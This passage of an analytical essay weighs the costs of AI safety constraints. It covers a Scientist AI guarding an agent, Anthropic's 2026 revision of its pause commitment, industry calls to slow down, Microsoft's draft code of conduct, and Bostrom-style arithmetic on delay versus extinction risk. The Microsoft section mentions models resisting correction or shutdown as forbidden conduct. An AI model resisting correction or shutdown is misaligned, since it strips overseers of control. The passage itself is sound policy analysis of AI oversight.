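If Branwen is right about learning, a Scientist AI will fall behind in research, since an agent can run an experiment while the Scientist AI has to wait for a person to do it. Under Amdahl's law, this disadvantage should be severe in software, where an experiment may take seconds, and slight in medicine, where a trial takes years however quickly somebody approves it.

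Bengio's proposal also has a use that doesn't require tools to compete with agents. A Scientist AI could monitor an ordinary agent, estimate the probability that each proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the probability was too high. Agents with a guard would then compete with agents without one, and the penalty would depend mainly on false alarms. In a 200-step task, a guard that wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless actions will interrupt 18% of tasks, and one that wrongly blocks 1% will interrupt 87%. The penalty will therefore rise as agents take on longer tasks unless the guard becomes more accurate.

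A guard seems more promising than a world without agents, because companies can keep the products their customers have already chosen. But they would have to trust the guard's probabilities in situations unlike any in its training data, which is where a guard matters most.

### Anthropic gives up pausing alone

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a more dangerous level of capability before it had adequate safeguards for that level. The promise did not depend on what other developers did.

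On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this promise with a plan for itself and a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. It said it could not commit to following the recommendations alone. Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the company struggled to convince others to act; the political climate had turned against regulation; and some safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible without collective action. As an example of such a safeguard, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

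Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that a lone pause could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do research on the most advanced models. The policy says that what matters is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". In Nozick's terms, Anthropic turned a side-constraint into a goal. It used to rule out developing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, whatever anyone else did. Now it tries to keep the total danger low, and may take a risk if it thinks others would otherwise take a bigger one.

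The old promise had placed little burden on Anthropic by then. The company reported that it had put its existing safeguards in place at reasonable cost, and the policy acknowledges that the feared situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic expected the constraint to become a heavy burden and loosened it beforehand, rather than pausing, falling behind and then giving up.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will hold back a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe, or until it loses the lead. If all its leading competitors can make strong safety arguments, it will match their standards, delaying if necessary. These are the situations in which a delay sets it back least against rivals. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it is in either of them, and it concedes in the policy that it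 will often lack the information to be sure.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outside observers believe Anthropic broke its word, and that some of them now consider such promises from any AI company worthless. The critics have a good point about trust, because companies will join a shared pause only if they believe one another's promises, and a company that drops a promise before it becomes hard to keep makes its next one less credible.

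### From a lone pause to a shared one

Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that capabilities had advanced so fast since the summer that safety work needed time to catch up. Herrera reports that he offered outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic. He also proposed common safety standards for companies in democratic countries. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another.

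This is consistent with the February decision, since delaying together removes most of the disadvantage of delaying alone. The position is also easy to hold while no agreement exists. Executives have said they would need government consent to avoid breaking American antitrust law, and President Trump dismissed their concerns as exaggerated. Huamani and Chan add that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the White House did not want to fall behind China. METR's estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time came two months after the executives' statements. It shows no slowdown, although developers had probably begun work on many of the models it covers before September.

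Microsoft took a different approach in the same week, publishing a 37-page draft code of conduct. The code will guide its models from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that the models must never resist correction or shutdown and must treat any breach of the code as a failure. If a model can complete a task only by breaking the rules, it has to fail the task.

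That is a side-constraint in Nozick's strict form, but it applies to what a finished model does, not to whether Microsoft builds one. The loss in capability depends on how often the rules leave no way to finish a task. If they block 2% of tasks, Microsoft's customers lose 2% of the work. Some will be glad to, because they would not have wanted their agent to break into another company's computer. The code could therefore be one of the constraints that customers will pay for. It is still a draft, so there is no evidence yet of how much work it would block.

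### Ten million years for one percentage point

Over the very long term, the length of a delay matters much less than whether it changes how things turn out. Bostrom made the best-known case for this in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which begins with an argument for speed. If humanity could eventually settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, it could support so many people that each second of delay loses the chance of about 100 trillion human lives. By this argument, any refusal that slows technology seems disastrous.

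Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose the settled future would last T years and be equally valuable throughout. A delay of d years loses a fraction d/T of its value, and raising humanity's chance of reaching it by Δp gains a fraction Δp, so the delay is worthwhile if Δp is greater than d/T. If T is a billion years, raising that chance by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to ten million years, and a three-month delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than one in four billion.

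The formula assumes that waiting is otherwise safe. If nuclear war and other dangers carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and the delayed technology would have removed them, a ten-year delay would add about one percentage point of risk. The delay would be worthwhile only if it made the technology itself safer by more than that. Bostrom's argument therefore supports caution only when delay reduces the total risk, and could otherwise favour haste.

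### Delays and permanent changes

Ord's curve of humanity's value over time extends the argument to outcomes less extreme than extinction. The loss from a delay depends on what determines when humanity ends. If the end comes on a fixed date, such as that of an unavoidable natural disaster, a three-year delay means three fewer years at the highest level. If it comes a certain time after humanity reaches some stage of development, the delay also postpones the end, and humanity loses nothing overall.

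The table assumes that a capability would be equally valuable every year until a fixed end a million years from now. It compares the losses with and without a 1% annual discount, which makes later benefits count for less.

| Kind of gap | Share of total value lost, no discounting | Share lost, discounting at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year delay | 0.0003% | 3% |
| 10% shortfall that closes after 50 years | 0.0005% | 4% |
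| 1% shortfall that never closes | 1% | 1% |
| Extra 1% chance of extinction at the start | 1% | 1% |

Without discounting, a lasting penalty of 1% is over 3,000 times as bad as the three-year delay. A slowdown in progress falls between the two if the technology has a ceiling, because people eventually reach it. If there is no ceiling, a slowdown can outweigh everything else in the table.

This does not make every lasting penalty important. The missing halon substitute affects a tiny share of what people value, and engineers are unlikely to go a million years without finding one. If Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is true, few capability gaps last that long, and permanent losses come mainly from extinction or an irreversible bad choice.

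A brief delay can have permanent effects if it determines who makes a lasting choice. Suppose the first developer to build an extremely powerful AI could shape how the world is governed from then on. A careful developer that paused for three months might let a careless one get there first, and the harm could last long after the gap in time horizons had closed. This is the strongest reason to worry about small penalties in a race, but it depends on the lead being decisive, which is speculative. If followers can catch up, the three months make little difference.

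### Discounting the future and counting present lives

If we discount the future by 1% a year, the three-year delay becomes three times as bad as the permanent shortfall. One percentage point of safety is then worth a delay of about one year rather than ten million. Someone who discounts the future should therefore care much more about how quickly people find a detour.

A discount of 1% a year is hard to justify if all lives matter equally, because it counts one death today as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now. A better reason to discount is that humanity may not survive to enjoy the later benefits. But a 1% discount for that reason implies that humanity can expect to last only about another century. If the chance of extinction is lower, the discount should be lower too, and it then weakens Bostrom's conclusion much less.

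A different objection is that a delay harms people alive now, whereas people who never come into existence lose nothing. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean 30 million more deaths. An extra percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 82 million expected deaths among the 8.2 billion people now living. If only their deaths count, removing that percentage point of risk would justify a delay of up to about 2.7 years.

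That estimate is rough. Most people who die of disease are old, so counting years of life instead of deaths would justify a longer wait, unless AI could also greatly extend old people's lives. Bostrom accepted that someone who cares only about existing people must weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that those people die of old age before the technology arrives. Such a person can still favour a pause of several months, but only if it makes AI noticeably safer. Cutting the risk by one in four billion would save about two of the people now alive, while a three-month delay might lead to the deaths of more than seven million of them.

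For most of the refusals in other fields, nobody has shown any effect on the risk of extinction, so Bostrom's argument gives almost no guidance on whether governments should have banned CFC inhalers or stopped cosmetics testing on animals. Those decisions mostly affect people and animals alive at the time or soon afterwards, and a detour that takes twenty years to succeed can come too late for many of them.
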